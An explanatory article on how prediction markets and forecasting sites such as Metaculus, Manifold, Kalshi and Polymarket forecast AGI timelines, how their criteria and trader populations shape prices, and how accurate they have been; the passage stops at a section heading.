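- It passes a Turing test, in which judges converse with a machine and a human and try to tell them apart. The test must be of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest for conversational programs.
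- It scores at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences whose pronouns make sense only to a reader with common sense.
- It reaches the 75th percentile on the maths section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
- It learns the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explores all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

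The system must also be "unified", so that it can, for example, explain its answer to an SAT problem or describe the game while playing it. A developer therefore can't qualify by combining four specialised programs.

Much of this list is out of date. The Loebner Prize was last held in 2019. The required SAT score is modest, but developers now rarely publish the vast collections of text they train models on, so outsiders can't count the SAT exams in them. Companies have little to gain from teaching their best chatbots a 1984 Atari game under a time limit. Turing tests still take place. A trader commenting on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* linked to an experiment in which judges took GPT-4.5, a 2025 OpenAI model instructed to act human, for the real person 73% of the time. People could disagree about whether that test was of the Loebner kind.

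An AI could therefore have all four abilities for years before anyone ran the tests. But a "confident credible statement" by the developers is enough to resolve the question. If people dispute the statement, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses vote on it.

The harder question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), opened in August of the same year. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a market that copies its rules, gives the criteria in full:

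- The system passes a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges ask difficult questions and do their best to unmask it.
- With suitable robot hardware, it assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people.
- It averages at least 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, and gets at least 75% in every subject.
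- It solves at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming exercises, at the first attempt.

Metaculus has since relaxed the third item. The wording of 15 March 2026, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, requires only the 90% average. The change is small, since GPT-4o already averaged 88.7% in 2024, but many forecasts date from before the change. APPS is a bigger problem. GPT-4 scored 22% on it, and by early 2025 few people were reporting scores for the newest models on either benchmark. The car is also getting harder to find, and Metaculus now links to an archived copy of the publisher's assembly guides.

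The model Ferrari probably keeps the date late, because building it is the only task that requires physical work. Another Metaculus question supports this. In October 2026, forecasters expected the first superintelligent AI about 28 months after the first weakly general one. Counting from September 2027, that gives January 2030, ten months before the median for the "general AI system". A year earlier, the same calculation gave July 2030, almost three years before the median at that time. Medians from separate questions can't strictly be added this way, and only 357 people had answered the superintelligence question. Still, many forecasters seem to think a superintelligence could exist before anyone has demonstrated a machine that can build the model car.

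Manifold's copy of this question stood at 2036 on 18 April 2026, when the Metaculus median was around the start of 2033. The two questions have nearly identical rules, so most of the gap may come from comparing an average with a median. Manifold displays an expected date, which is an average, and a few very late possibilities can make the average much later than the median. If 2028, 2032 and 2060 are equally likely, the median is 2032 but the average is 2040. Manifold's market also runs to 2100 and had only 23 traders, so a few who expected a very late date could have moved it a long way.

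Some traders think even the harder checklist is too easy. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* will resolve based on whether its creator is comfortable calling whatever system settles the Metaculus question AGI. By April 2026, seven traders had priced "too weak" at 76%.

### Why the dates moved later while AI improved

Between August 2025 and July 2026, AI systems became much more capable, yet the median forecast date for weakly general AI on Metaculus moved 16 months further into the future. It then moved most of the way back.

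| Date of reading | Weakly general AI | Time still to wait | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 February 2025 | — | — | April 2030 |
| 31 August 2025 | April 2027 | 20 months | — |
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | 24 months | June 2033 |
| 20 June 2026 | June 2028 | 24 months | February 2033 |
| 26 July 2026 | August 2028 | 25 months | October 2032 |
| 26 October 2026 | September 2027 | 10 months | November 2030 |

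A general loss of confidence in rapid progress is the better explanation for why AGI forecasts moved later in 2025, since the list of neglected tests can't account for the same movement under three different sets of rules. On Metaculus, the forecast date for the weak question moved six months later between the end of August and the end of October. The date for the harder question, which uses different tests, had moved three years later since February. Manifold's yearly prices for AGI, which don't depend on any benchmark, also fell heavily.

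The criteria explain the next eight months better. From 30 October 2025 to 20 June 2026, the weak median moved eight months later, keeping pace with the calendar, while the median for the harder question moved four months earlier. Forecasters would move the weak median this way if they were waiting for an event with a fixed chance of happening each month, such as someone deciding to run an old Atari test. They would always expect to wait another two years, so each month without news would move the date a month later. Inattention would not have this effect, because the date stays the same when nobody updates their forecast. The two questions may have diverged for other reasons, such as progress in robotics, which matters only to the harder one.

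Then both medians moved earlier, the weak one by almost a year and the other by nearly two. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its strongest model, in early September 2026, between the last two readings. The model is a plausible cause, but the readings are three months apart and there was other AI news in that time. The medians moved even though nobody had revived the Loebner Prize, so the criteria delay the date but don't fully determine it. A more impressive model also makes a "confident credible statement" from its developers more likely. The latest prices from Manifold and the cash exchanges in the first table all predate Astra, so comparing them directly with Metaculus's October figures would exaggerate the disagreement between the sites.

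In October, the Metaculus quartiles for weakly general AI, the dates before which forecasters place 25% and 75% of the probability, were 23 September 2026 and 1 November 2029. The first date had already passed. The rules allow for this because the question resolves to the day a qualifying system was first publicly described, even if the panel accepts it much later. Forecasters may have been giving a one-in-four chance that such a system was already public. Some of that probability may also come from people who forecast an early date and never updated it.

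Nearly all of the well-known drop in the harder question's AGI forecast happened in a single year, around the time that chatbots became popular. In 2023 The Decoder reported a median of October 2031, down from mid-2057 a year before. The median has since stayed between 2030 and 2033, and as of October 2026 it is only about a year earlier than the 2023 figure.

### From yearly prices to a distribution

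A Manifold user called RemNi created a market for almost every year from 2023 to the late 2040s, all with the same definition of AGI. The AI must be able to do any intellectual task a human can, and it must learn quickly and from experience. Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2028?* resolves to Yes if someone creates and publicly announces such a system before 1 January 2028.

Each market covers all the years before its deadline, so subtracting one price from the next gives the chance that AGI arrives between the two deadlines. In February 2025 the prices were 14% before 2026, 47% before 2028 and 57% before 2029. These implied a 14% chance for 2025, 33% for 2026–2027, 10% for 2028 and 43% for later or never. The prices from April and May 2026 imply 3% for the rest of 2026, 12% for 2027, 14% for 2028 and 71% for later or never.

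A YES share for a later AGI deadline should never be cheaper than one for an earlier deadline. If "before 2028" stood at 30% and "before 2029" at 25%, a trader could buy YES on 2029 for Ṁ0.25 and NO on 2028 for Ṁ0.70, spending Ṁ0.95 in total. The YES share would pay Ṁ1 if AGI came before 2028, the NO share would pay Ṁ1 if it came after 2028, and both would pay if it came during 2028. The trader would receive at least Ṁ1 in every case, and people making this trade would push the two prices back into order.

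The distribution also shows how much the mere passing of time should change a forecast. Imagine 100 possible futures as traders saw them in February 2025. AGI arrives during 2025 in 14 of them and in 2026 or 2027 in another 33. Once 2025 has ended without AGI, the first 14 drop out, which leaves 86:

P(before 2028, given no AGI in 2025) = (47 − 14) / (100 − 14) = 33 / 86 = 38%

The same calculation for "before 2029" gives 43 / 86, or 50%. A trader who learned nothing in 2025 except that AGI had not arrived should have lowered their estimates from 47% to 38% and from 57% to 50%.

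Manifold's traders went much further. The price for "before 2028" was 15% on 9 May 2026, with 305 traders, and Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2029?* was at 29% three weeks earlier. Another four months had passed by May. If the 33 futures are spread evenly over 2026 and 2027, those months remove between five and six of them and lower the expected price to about 34%. The passage of time doesn't explain the rest of the drop to 15%.

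In the comments on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2027?*, which stood at 5% in February 2026 and 3% in May, a trader asked why the price had fallen. Another replied that hype had been very high after OpenAI announced o3, a model built to reason at length, and had faded once people used the models that followed. That person then noticed that the price had started falling before o3 was released. Someone else attributed the fall to RemNi leaving the site, which meant moderators would resolve the markets and "be predictably more conservative".

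If that is right, part of the fall came from traders adjusting to stricter judging, not necessarily from greater pessimism about AI. On 2 November 2025 a moderator put stricter rules in writing by tying the whole series to another Manifold market, *In what specific year will we hit AGI?*. If that market resolves NO for a given year and every year before it, RemNi's market for that deadline also resolves NO. If it resolves YES for any of those years, the moderators will still "dig into the nitty gritty". A YES in RemNi's markets now requires passing two tests instead of one, which can only lower its probability.

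At the end of October 2025, the market that now governs the series had 40 traders and an unfinished definition, and its creator was telling people not to trade yet. He was betting in it himself and had promised to resolve it fairly. His draft definition uses the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner's idea of a drop-in remote worker, an AI that an employer could hire in place of a person working from home. AI must be the sensible choice for almost every such job, legal and public-relations objections aside, and an AI that is both slower and more expensive than a human doesn't count. He later pointed to a Google DeepMind paper that grades AI as competent, expert or virtuoso, but he hadn't chosen a grade, and a virtuoso AI could easily arrive years after a competent one.

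Other Manifold markets avoid the problem by using someone else's definition. One of them, *By which years will AGI be released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?*, uses a score that the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues designed to describe the mind of a well-educated adult. Ten abilities count for 10 points each, including mathematics, working memory and the ability to keep learning new information. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 27% and GPT-5 58%. The threshold of more than 95% is strict, because a model that was perfect at everything else but could form no lasting memories would get only 90%. Prices in October 2025 implied an even chance of AGI by late 2030, but this is a rather loose estimate because the market had only 11 traders.

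Manifold's *What will be the first year that a poll majority says* lets the site's users decide what counts as AGI. Its creator, who wanted to find out what people would come to mean by the word, promised to ask them every January whether there had been AGI in the previous year. The market resolves to the first year for which most say yes. In April 2025 the most likely year was 2025 itself, at 17%, but this was probably one person's opinion, because the five traders had bet only Ṁ143 between them and one user had an open order for Ṁ55 of YES on 2025 at exactly 17%.

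Manifold's *Will AI achieve AGI (Artificial General Intelligence) by 2030?* has a detailed four-part definition and stood at 50% in May 2026. Ten traders had bet Ṁ291. Many Manifold markets open at 50%, so in a market this small, the price may just be the starting price.

### Betting on an announcement

In February 2025, Polymarket's traders gave a 27% chance, and Kalshi's a 24% chance, that OpenAI would announce that year that it had created AGI. People often quoted these prices as the odds of AGI itself, which then stood at 14% on Manifold. Anyone who accepted both the Polymarket and Manifold figures would have to see at least a 13% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI in a year when Manifold's definition had not been met, since AGI under that definition could account for at most 14 of the 27 points.

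A company might announce AGI to attract customers and investors, or hold back because of its contracts. OpenAI had reportedly agreed with Microsoft that Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's technology once AGI was achieved, and the two had reportedly defined AGI as a system able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. Under that definition, a system could qualify on financial grounds before computer scientists considered it AGI. A bet that OpenAI will announce AGI also pays nothing if Google gets there first and OpenAI makes no announcement about its own systems.

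Traders who bet on a 2025 AGI announcement almost certainly lost their money. By 30 October, Metaculus forecasters gave a 1% chance that any major lab would claim AGI that year, and a question on whether OpenAI would call GPT-5 AGI within 30 days of its release resolved NO. The following spring, traders were still betting on a first announcement. Sometime between those dates, The Information reported Kalshi and Polymarket prices of 11% to 15% for an announcement "next year", roughly half the chance traders had given 2025 at the start of that year.

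Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a page on the cryptocurrency wallet's website, shows what appears to be Kalshi's contract. The title is about achieving AGI, but the rules mention only an announcement, which OpenAI itself verifies. On 3 April 2026, the prices implied a 15% chance of an announcement before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. In February, Manifold's traders had given AGI before 2027 a 5% chance. If 2026 ends without an announcement and traders learn nothing else, the price for an announcement before 2028 should fall from 26% to 13% (11 / 85) on New Year's Day.

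### Experts and narrow targets

Surveys of experts give later dates than nearly all of these markets. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, reported in June 2026 that its expert panel gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The institute's definition requires AGI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming the panel does agree before 2100, the median year was 2050 among the experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with a proven record of unusually accurate forecasts. Metaculus's medians don't depend on such an assumption. Without it, the experts gave AGI only about a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 (half of 80%), so their even-chance date is later than 2050.

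*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compares the markets with a 2023 survey of AI researchers by AI Impacts. The survey's median date was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines. Prediction markets and models based on computing power gave dates in the 2030s.

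Sarma and colleagues attribute much of this disagreement to forecasts predicting different things. Some are about what AI can do in a demonstration, others about its use across the economy. Markets rely heavily on the first kind because traders want a result that can be checked, which is easier for a demonstration than for an economic transformation. On this view, market dates are early because the events are narrower than what most people mean by AGI.

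The two Metaculus questions fit this well. Each has about the same number of forecasters, and they put the easier checklist three years before the harder one. Manifold's prices in February 2025 don't fit. Its yearly series had the broadest definition of any of these markets, with no benchmarks, and an even-chance date in the spring of 2028. Metaculus's concrete checklist was a narrower target, but its median was April 2030, two years later.

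A question with a checklist of tests can have a later date because a system must pass all of them. Suppose each of four tests has an 80% chance of being passed by some date, and the results are independent. The chance that a system has passed all four is then 0.8⁴, or 41%. Real abilities tend to improve together, so the drop is smaller in practice, but adding a requirement never makes the date earlier. A narrow question gets an early date only if its tests are easy and someone will run them. Traders on a vague question may expect a lenient judge and an early date, but the judge may turn out to be strict, as happened on Manifold.

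Definitions don't explain all of the differences. Sarma and colleagues say that people with similar training still reach very different dates from the same data. Rewording a question without changing its definition can also move survey answers by ten to fifteen years. In January 2024, soon after the survey, AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Prediction Markets* (2024) found that markets and forecasting sites gave dates from 2031 to 2038, nine to sixteen years before the survey's 2047. Wording alone could produce most of that gap, even before accounting for differences between researchers and traders.

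The RAND report needs some checking. Sarma and colleagues disclose that language models did the primary drafting, while human researchers directed, reviewed and fact-checked the work. They write that Metaculus's estimates had fallen to five years from 2025, even for the question that includes robotics. This was true in February 2025, when that question's median was April 2030, but by October 2025 the median was June 2033. They also treat the fact that forecasts from several independent methods have all moved earlier as evidence. The forecasts did move earlier over the past five years as a whole, but in the year before the report was written, both Metaculus and Manifold moved later.

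## Whose beliefs does a market price express?

In April 2026 Manifold's traders priced AGI before 2029 at 29%, but the average of their own estimates could in theory have been as low as 8% or as high as 50%, depending on how they bet. Economists argued about this gap between price and average belief twenty years ago, and their models help to show when a price fairly summarizes what traders think. Even a perfect summary would cover only the people who trade, who are few and rather unusual.

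### Price and average belief

Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, criticized economists for calling prices "market probabilities" based on vague arguments, and worked out what a price reveals when traders disagree. In the simplest version of his model, all traders have the same amount to bet and none can move the price alone. They are also risk-neutral (they care only about their expected winnings), so each trader stakes everything if the price differs even slightly from her own estimate of the probability.

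Suppose 100 traders have $60 each, and YES costs 60 cents and NO 40 cents. Anyone who puts the chance above 60% spends all her money on YES and gets 100 shares. Anyone who puts it below 60% spends all his on NO and gets 150 shares. As in an order book, every YES share needs a matching NO share. The numbers match only if 60 people buy YES and 40 buy NO, which gives 6,000 shares on each side. For any price π, if f is the fraction of traders buying YES, the same reasoning gives

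f / π = (1 − f) / (1 − π), and so f = π

A price of 60% therefore means that 60% of the traders think the event is more likely than that. It doesn't show how much more likely they think it is. The average belief is lowest if the 60 buyers of YES are barely above 60% and the other 40 think the event is impossible:

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0 = 36%

It is highest if the 60 are certain that the event will happen and the other 40 are barely below 60%:

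0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 84%

With π in place of 0.6, these limits are π² and 2π − π².

| Price | Lowest possible average belief | Highest possible average belief |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| 29% | 8.4% | 49.6% |
| 60% | 36% | 84% |
| 95% | 90.25% | 99.75% |

Manski points out that prices near 0 or 1 give the narrowest range for traders' average belief. That is true in percentage points, but the range can still be too wide to show how worried traders are about an unlikely disaster. At a price of 5%, their average belief could be anywhere from one chance in 400 to nearly one in ten.

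Unequal wealth can widen the gap between the price and the average belief, because traders in the model are weighted by their money. Suppose nine traders give an event a 20% chance and a tenth gives it 90%. Their average belief is 27%, but if the tenth has as much money as the other nine together, the price in the model is 50%. In a thin Manifold market, one person's mana may determine the price.

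Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, reply that Manski's model is a worst case. In his model, someone who believes 61% bets as heavily against a price of 60% as someone who is certain. Wolfers and Zitzewitz instead start with traders who have logarithmic utility, which means that they value each doubling of their wealth equally and so never risk all of it on something they doubt. At price π, a trader with wealth y and belief q buys

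y × (q − π) / (π × (1 − π))

shares of YES, or sells if the result is negative. With $100 and a price of 60%, she spends $25 if she believes 70% and $50 if she believes 80%. Bets grow in proportion to disagreement, so buying and selling balance exactly when the price equals the average belief. In Manski's lowest case, the 40 people who think the event is impossible would sell heavily at 60%, the others would buy almost nothing, and the price would fall to 36%.

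This exact match requires that traders' wealth and beliefs be unrelated. If they are related, the price is an average of beliefs weighted by wealth. With other attitudes to risk, the price differs from the average belief, but usually only slightly. When Wolfers and Zitzewitz spread beliefs evenly over ten percentage points, the price was typically within one point of the average, though risk-neutral traders produced larger gaps. Doubling the spread widened the gaps, which were greatest at prices close to 0 or 1.

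Wolfers and Zitzewitz also compared prices with people's stated beliefs. In a free contest on American football, an average of 1,320 people per game estimated each team's chance of winning, and market prices were close to the average estimate. On the eve of the 2004 presidential election, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents, while about 62% of people polled thought he was likelier to win than John Kerry. Under every set of assumptions that Wolfers and Zitzewitz tried, these two figures implied that people on average gave Bush a 54% to 59% chance of winning. However, this assumes that the traders thought like the general public, and prices tend to be closest to the average belief when they are near 50%.

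Opinions on AI are further apart than those in the simulations. Sarma and colleagues cite a Forecasting Research Institute panel that forecast whether AI will solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million reward, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at about 81% or more, and another quarter put it at about 30% or less. The middle half of the forecasts therefore spans about 51 percentage points, whereas the simulations spread everyone's beliefs over 10 or 20. Wolfers and Zitzewitz warn that their result may not hold when beliefs are very dispersed, especially if people fall into two camps. The dispute over AI catastrophe fits that description fairly well, so their result is least reassuring on the questions that divide accelerationists from their opponents.

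Even when a price matches the average belief, it doesn't show how much people disagree. If 60 people are sure of YES and 40 are sure of NO, the price is 60% in both models, the same as if all 100 thought the probability was 60%.

Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004), a blog post answering Manski's first draft, called the argument something of a red herring. It argued that nobody had claimed a price was the traders' average belief, only that it was a good predictor, perhaps the best. That is a fair defence of using prices to forecast, but it doesn't justify journalists quoting them as what people believe.

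### Who trades

In March 2026, 88% of American adults said they had never traded on a site like Kalshi or Polymarket, and 1% said they traded at least weekly, according to Verasight's *Nearly nine in ten have never traded on event-contract platforms* (2026). FiftyPlusOne's *How Americans feel about prediction markets* reports an Ipsos poll from about the same time, which found that 42% had never heard of prediction markets, 3% had used Kalshi in the previous six months, and 1% had used Polymarket.

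Most traders are interested in subjects other than AI. Pew Research Center's *What we know about the typical Polymarket user* (2026) followed nearly 12,000 accounts for six weeks and found that sport, politics and cryptocurrency made up nearly all the trading. The median account placed 46 trades, and the average trade was worth $6.50. Pew drew its sample from recent trades on ten popular events, so it probably missed people who only bet on obscure AI contracts.

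Wolfers and Zitzewitz suggest that a wealth-weighted average may predict better than a simple one, because accurate traders should grow rich and gain influence. The Polymarket figures give this little support. Among the accounts with at least 1,000 trades, 33% lost more than $1,000 in those six weeks and 27% made more than $1,000. Some of the losers may have been unlucky over such a short period, but heavy trading is evidently not a sign of knowledge. *Manifold Markets isn't very good* lists ways to gain wealth on Manifold besides being accurate: users can buy mana, earn it by asking popular questions, or collect it by betting on tasks they set for themselves.

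Manifold's users are much more interested in AI. Many early users came from LessWrong, the rationalist forum founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who trades on Manifold himself. *Survey Results Pt. 4*, a user's survey of about 150 others, suggests that they share some of the forum's opinions. It included Newcomb's problem, in which a nearly infallible predictor has put $1 million in a closed box only if it expects you to take that box alone and leave a second box containing $1,000. Professional philosophers are divided, with slightly more of them taking both boxes. Among the Manifold users surveyed, 129 would take only the closed box, the usual answer on LessWrong, and 13 would take both. Asked what happens after death, nine expected a superintelligence or other advanced technology to resurrect them, and eight expected heaven or hell. The respondents were also more heavily male and Democratic than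 the survey's writer had predicted. They were volunteers, so the survey may over-represent the most committed users.

A Manifold price on AI is best read as the opinion of a well-informed subculture, weighted by mana. That doesn't prove the price wrong, and a community that has thought about AI for fifteen years may well forecast it better than the public does. But if its members share a mistake, betting against each other won't cancel it out, and an outsider who could profit from correcting it has to find the market first.

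Less is known about who uses Metaculus. Sarma and colleagues warn that certain kinds of technologist may be overrepresented on forecasting sites. Some people use both Metaculus and Manifold. One forecaster who ranks reasonably well on both wrote the Effective Altruism Forum essay *Manifold Markets isn't very good*.

A price is also a poor stand-in for expert opinion, partly because experts disagree. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and specialists spent months in a structured debate about the dangers of AI, and according to Sarma and colleagues, they still disagreed substantially at the end. Yet when the Forecasting Research Institute later asked a panel of experts and a group of superforecasters when AGI would arrive, their median dates were only three years apart. Rough agreement about when AGI will arrive doesn't mean the two groups agree about how dangerous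 it will be.

### The statement that leaked

Markets can reveal things that no survey would. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety was collecting signatures for a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would sign it. On 20 May a new Manifold user who already knew that the statement was in preparation opened three markets on whether another well-known letter or statement on AI risk would appear by the end of May, June or July. The May market started at 50% and quickly fell to 10%, because most traders saw no sign that anyone was about to publish one.

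On the first day, the only buyer of YES was firstuserhere, a well-known trader who worked in AI. He later said he had suspected a statement was coming but hadn't known the date. Each of his bets, around Ṁ300 (then worth about $3), made the price jump, and other traders then pushed it back down. The market's creator bought YES the next day. The Center for AI Safety, worried that a leak would spoil its press plans, asked the creator to delete the market. He sold his shares and asked Manifold to remove the page, but Manifold had no policy of deleting markets to protect secrets. He then hid some comments and took the market off the public list, which only made people more curious.

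By 23 May a trader called Hyperion had seen the text, the list of signatories and the release date, and had told two others. All three bet heavily on YES. Firstuserhere recognised some of the new buyers as former colleagues, contacted them and learned the date. Insiders then filled the comments with jokes, which convinced some people that the high price was just for fun. A few insiders agreed not to buy above 55% so they could keep buying cheaply. The price settled near 50%, although several buyers knew almost exactly what would happen.

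Manifold's top trader, Jack, was 95% sure that someone had inside information. He noticed that firstuserhere was paying up to 90% for June and July but much less for May, and concluded that the date was still uncertain. On 29 May he put the chance of a May release at 55%. He had bet against May and on the later months, and he lost a lot of mana on the May market. He sized his bets by the Kelly criterion, a gambler's rule equivalent to the logarithmic utility in Wolfers and Zitzewitz's model. Another trader, Mira, bought more than Ṁ150,000 of YES after questioning firstuserhere privately.

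The statement appeared on 30 May. Katja Grace, a researcher who had signed it, had stayed up refreshing the page and bought YES as soon as she saw the text. Her purchase raised the price from 59% to 92%. The Center for AI Safety announced the statement on Twitter 24 minutes later.

A survey of AI researchers that month would have mixed a few informed answers with hundreds of guesses, and the people who knew had good reason not to answer. The market gave them a reason to act on what they knew, and strangers noticed more than a week early. But the price alone was a poor guide, because someone who saw only 50% would have learned less than someone who, like Jack and Mira, looked at who was buying. The price came from a handful of insiders, a larger number of sceptics and some people who were there for the jokes, all betting against one another, rather than from the considered opinion of a crowd.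 Hyperion afterwards warned that many of Manifold's AI markets have heavy insider trading.

### Betting for fun, for a side or for effect

People who trade for amusement don't necessarily distort prices. In the Ipsos poll, half of the 96 people who had used a prediction market in the past six months gave entertainment as their main reason and 41% gave money, according to the American Institute for Boys and Men's *Most Americans see prediction markets as more like gambling than investing* (2026). Wolfers and Zitzewitz describe a market in which everyone agrees on the odds and trades only for excitement. The price in that market stays at the agreed odds because nobody wants to pay more than necessary for the fun.

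Loyalty is more of a problem, because it pushes the price in one direction. If Red Sox fans all back the Red Sox, the price stays accurate only when enough other people bet against them, either for profit or because they don't mind which side they take. A large sports market attracts such people, but a Manifold market with sixteen traders may not. Evidence of loyal betting on AI is mostly anecdotal. The trader who bought YES on federal pre-emption and called AI a hundred times more important than human rights sounds like a partisan, but may also have thought that the ban would pass.

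Competition for rank can distort forecasts too. The football contest paid prizes to its top three players, which tempted people to gamble. About 40% of players gave a team a 0% or 100% chance of winning in at least a tenth of their games. This was a bad strategy, as those players made up only 5% of the top 5% of finishers. Manifold also ranks its users, so some of them may place their boldest bets to climb the rankings.

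Some people bet in order to move the price. *Manifold Markets isn't very good* describes long-running markets, often on human extinction from AI, in which a few very rich users hold the price where they want it even though they are almost sure to lose mana. The essay suggests that they may think it right to draw attention to the danger. This is one user's interpretation of other people's motives, but the behaviour is hard to explain as an attempt to profit. Sarma and colleagues worry that people with money in AI companies also have an incentive to move prices so as to influence what others expect, but they don't document a case.

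### When forecasts shape beliefs

Anyone trying to influence opinion through a market price needs other people to believe the price, and those people often have good reason to. Wolfers and Zitzewitz describe two mock entries in the football contest that used market prices as their forecasts and finished seventh and ninth out of almost 2,000. A forecaster with no special knowledge of a question will usually do better by copying a good market than by trusting her own judgement.

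If many people do this, though, agreement with the price stops being evidence. Manski shows that a price stays the same when every trader moves part of the way towards it. In his lowest case, where the price is 60% and the average belief is 36%, if all the traders move halfway towards the price, their average rises to 48% while the price remains 60%. A survey would then find the average belief closer to the price, although nobody had learned anything about the event. In 2005 he wrote that nobody knew whether or how traders revise their beliefs towards the price.

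The same caution applies to the shared move towards earlier AGI dates that Sarma and colleagues treat as evidence. The surveys, markets and models use different methods, but the people who produce them can read one another's results. An AI researcher who sees the Metaculus median may give an earlier date in a survey, and a trader who reads about the survey may then buy YES. Some of the shared movement surely came from the same progress in AI. It is very hard to tell how much came from copying without asking people what they believed before they saw the other forecasts.

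A forecast can also change the event it is about. If the market on the extinction statement had reached the newspapers early, the Center for AI Safety would have had to respond before its press release was ready and while people were still signing. This didn't happen because the leak stayed mostly on Manifold, but the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said the market had created an unnecessary risk.

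### Prices, polls, surveys and panels

| Method | Whose views count | What gives a view more weight | What the number is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market price | Anyone who bets | More money and more willingness to risk it | The odds at which the betting has stopped for now |
| Public poll | A sample meant to resemble the population | Nothing, apart from corrections to the sample | The share of people who hold an opinion, or their average estimate |
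| Expert survey | Specialists who agree to answer | Nothing | A typical estimate, often with the spread around it |
| Scored panel | Chosen forecasters, whose answers the organisers check later | Nothing, or past accuracy | A typical estimate from people with a reason to be honest |

Prices and polls are easiest to confuse when their figures happen to be similar. Before the survey of Manifold's users, traders gave an 81% chance that taking one box would be the most popular answer to Newcomb's problem, and about 84% of respondents chose it. Leaking the results beforehand would have pushed the price to nearly 100% without changing the share of respondents who chose one box.

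An expert survey can show disagreement that a market price does not show, such as one quarter of the panel being at 81% and another at 30%. But respondents lose nothing by answering carelessly, and enthusiasts may be more willing to reply. Sarma and colleagues mention that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field.

Scoring gives people a reason to state what they really think. The football contest awarded 100 − 400 × (outcome − forecast)² points, a rescaled Brier score in which higher is better. A player who believed a team had a 70% chance of winning would expect to gain 16 points by forecasting 70% and to lose 20 by forecasting 100%. Players got their scores within days, but an expert who forecasts whether AI will solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 may have to wait until then.

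## How accurate have these markets been on AI?

Prediction markets and forecasting sites have a decent record on ordinary questions, and Metaculus did somewhat better than Manifold in the one comparison that used the same questions for both. Their record on AI is more mixed. AI has repeatedly passed hard tests sooner than forecasters expected, but in 2025 traders gave about a one-in-four chance to an announcement of AGI that never came.

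### Accuracy on questions of every kind

Probably in early 2023, a Metaculus employee compared Metaculus and Manifold on 64 yes/no questions that a bot had copied from Metaculus to Manifold. The employee averaged each site's Brier score (the squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better) over the time that both had the question open. Metaculus scored 0.084 and Manifold 0.107, and Metaculus did better on 48 of the 64 questions. A gap that consistent is unlikely to be luck, though many of the questions were about the war in Ukraine, so forecasts on them tended to be right or wrong together. The comparison may also have favored Metaculus, because the bot's operator picked questions to his own taste from a site whose users were already interested in them, and far more people forecast them on Metaculus than traded them on Manifold.

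People more often quote a wider gap, between the scores of 0.111 and 0.168 that Metaculus and Manifold report for themselves. Those scores cover different questions, and some questions are harder than others. Even a forecaster who knows the exact probability p of every event has an expected Brier score of

p × (1 − p)

because she can't know which way each event will fall. If every question on a site had a 13% chance of YES, she would score 0.11. If every question had a 21% chance, she would score 0.17. Two sites with equally perfect forecasters could therefore report almost exactly the scores that Metaculus and Manifold do. A Manifold employee made a similar argument in reply to a critic. Users had written more than 130,000 markets, he said, and the ones about their personal lives score worse than scientific questions. He still conceded that Metaculus performs better. On the matched questions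 the gap was 0.023, less than half the 0.057 between the two self-reported scores.

In Astral Codex Ten's annual forecasting contests, everyone is also scored on the same questions. Manifold's prices beat 99.5% of entrants in the 2022 contest. In the 2023 contest, they did worse than a simple average of forecasts from as many people as had traded in each market. Two contests are too few to show which result was typical.

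Manifold's calibration is good, but the critic found that events consistently happen less often than YES prices imply. Any trader could profit by selling YES across the site, which should remove this bias, but doing so ties up mana in thousands of small markets. The bias matters for AI because people usually word questions so that YES means a breakthrough. If it applies to those questions too, Manifold's prices overstate the likely pace of progress. The employee answered that Manifold is generally better calibrated than Kalshi or Polymarket. The critic replied that the chart the employee relied on makes Manifold look more reliable than it is, and that good calibration doesn't guarantee a good Brier score.

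The cash exchanges owe much of their reputation to the 2024 American presidential election, when Polymarket's traders favoured Donald Trump and the best-known polling models had the race about even. But one election is weak evidence. If one forecaster gives a candidate a 60% chance and another gives 50%, a win for that candidate should shift trust towards the first forecaster by a ratio of only 6 to 5. To find out whether cash improves accuracy, a student planned to compare at least 150 pairs of identical Polymarket and Manifold questions, using prices from a week before each was resolved. The student's own market on the result had 125 traders and showed a 44% chance that Polymarket would prove significantly more accurate (Manifold, 2025).

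There is surprisingly little evidence that having more traders makes a market's prices more accurate. The matched comparison showed no clear relationship between the number of forecasters and which site did better. An experienced Manifold trader replied that he had seen accuracy improve a lot with trading, and that some markets in the sample had probably drawn fewer than ten trades and were obviously mispriced. The mispriced question about an e/acc in the White House suggests he is probably right about the smallest markets. But having many traders doesn't guarantee accuracy, as the best-known AI market on Manifold showed with thousands of them.

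### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

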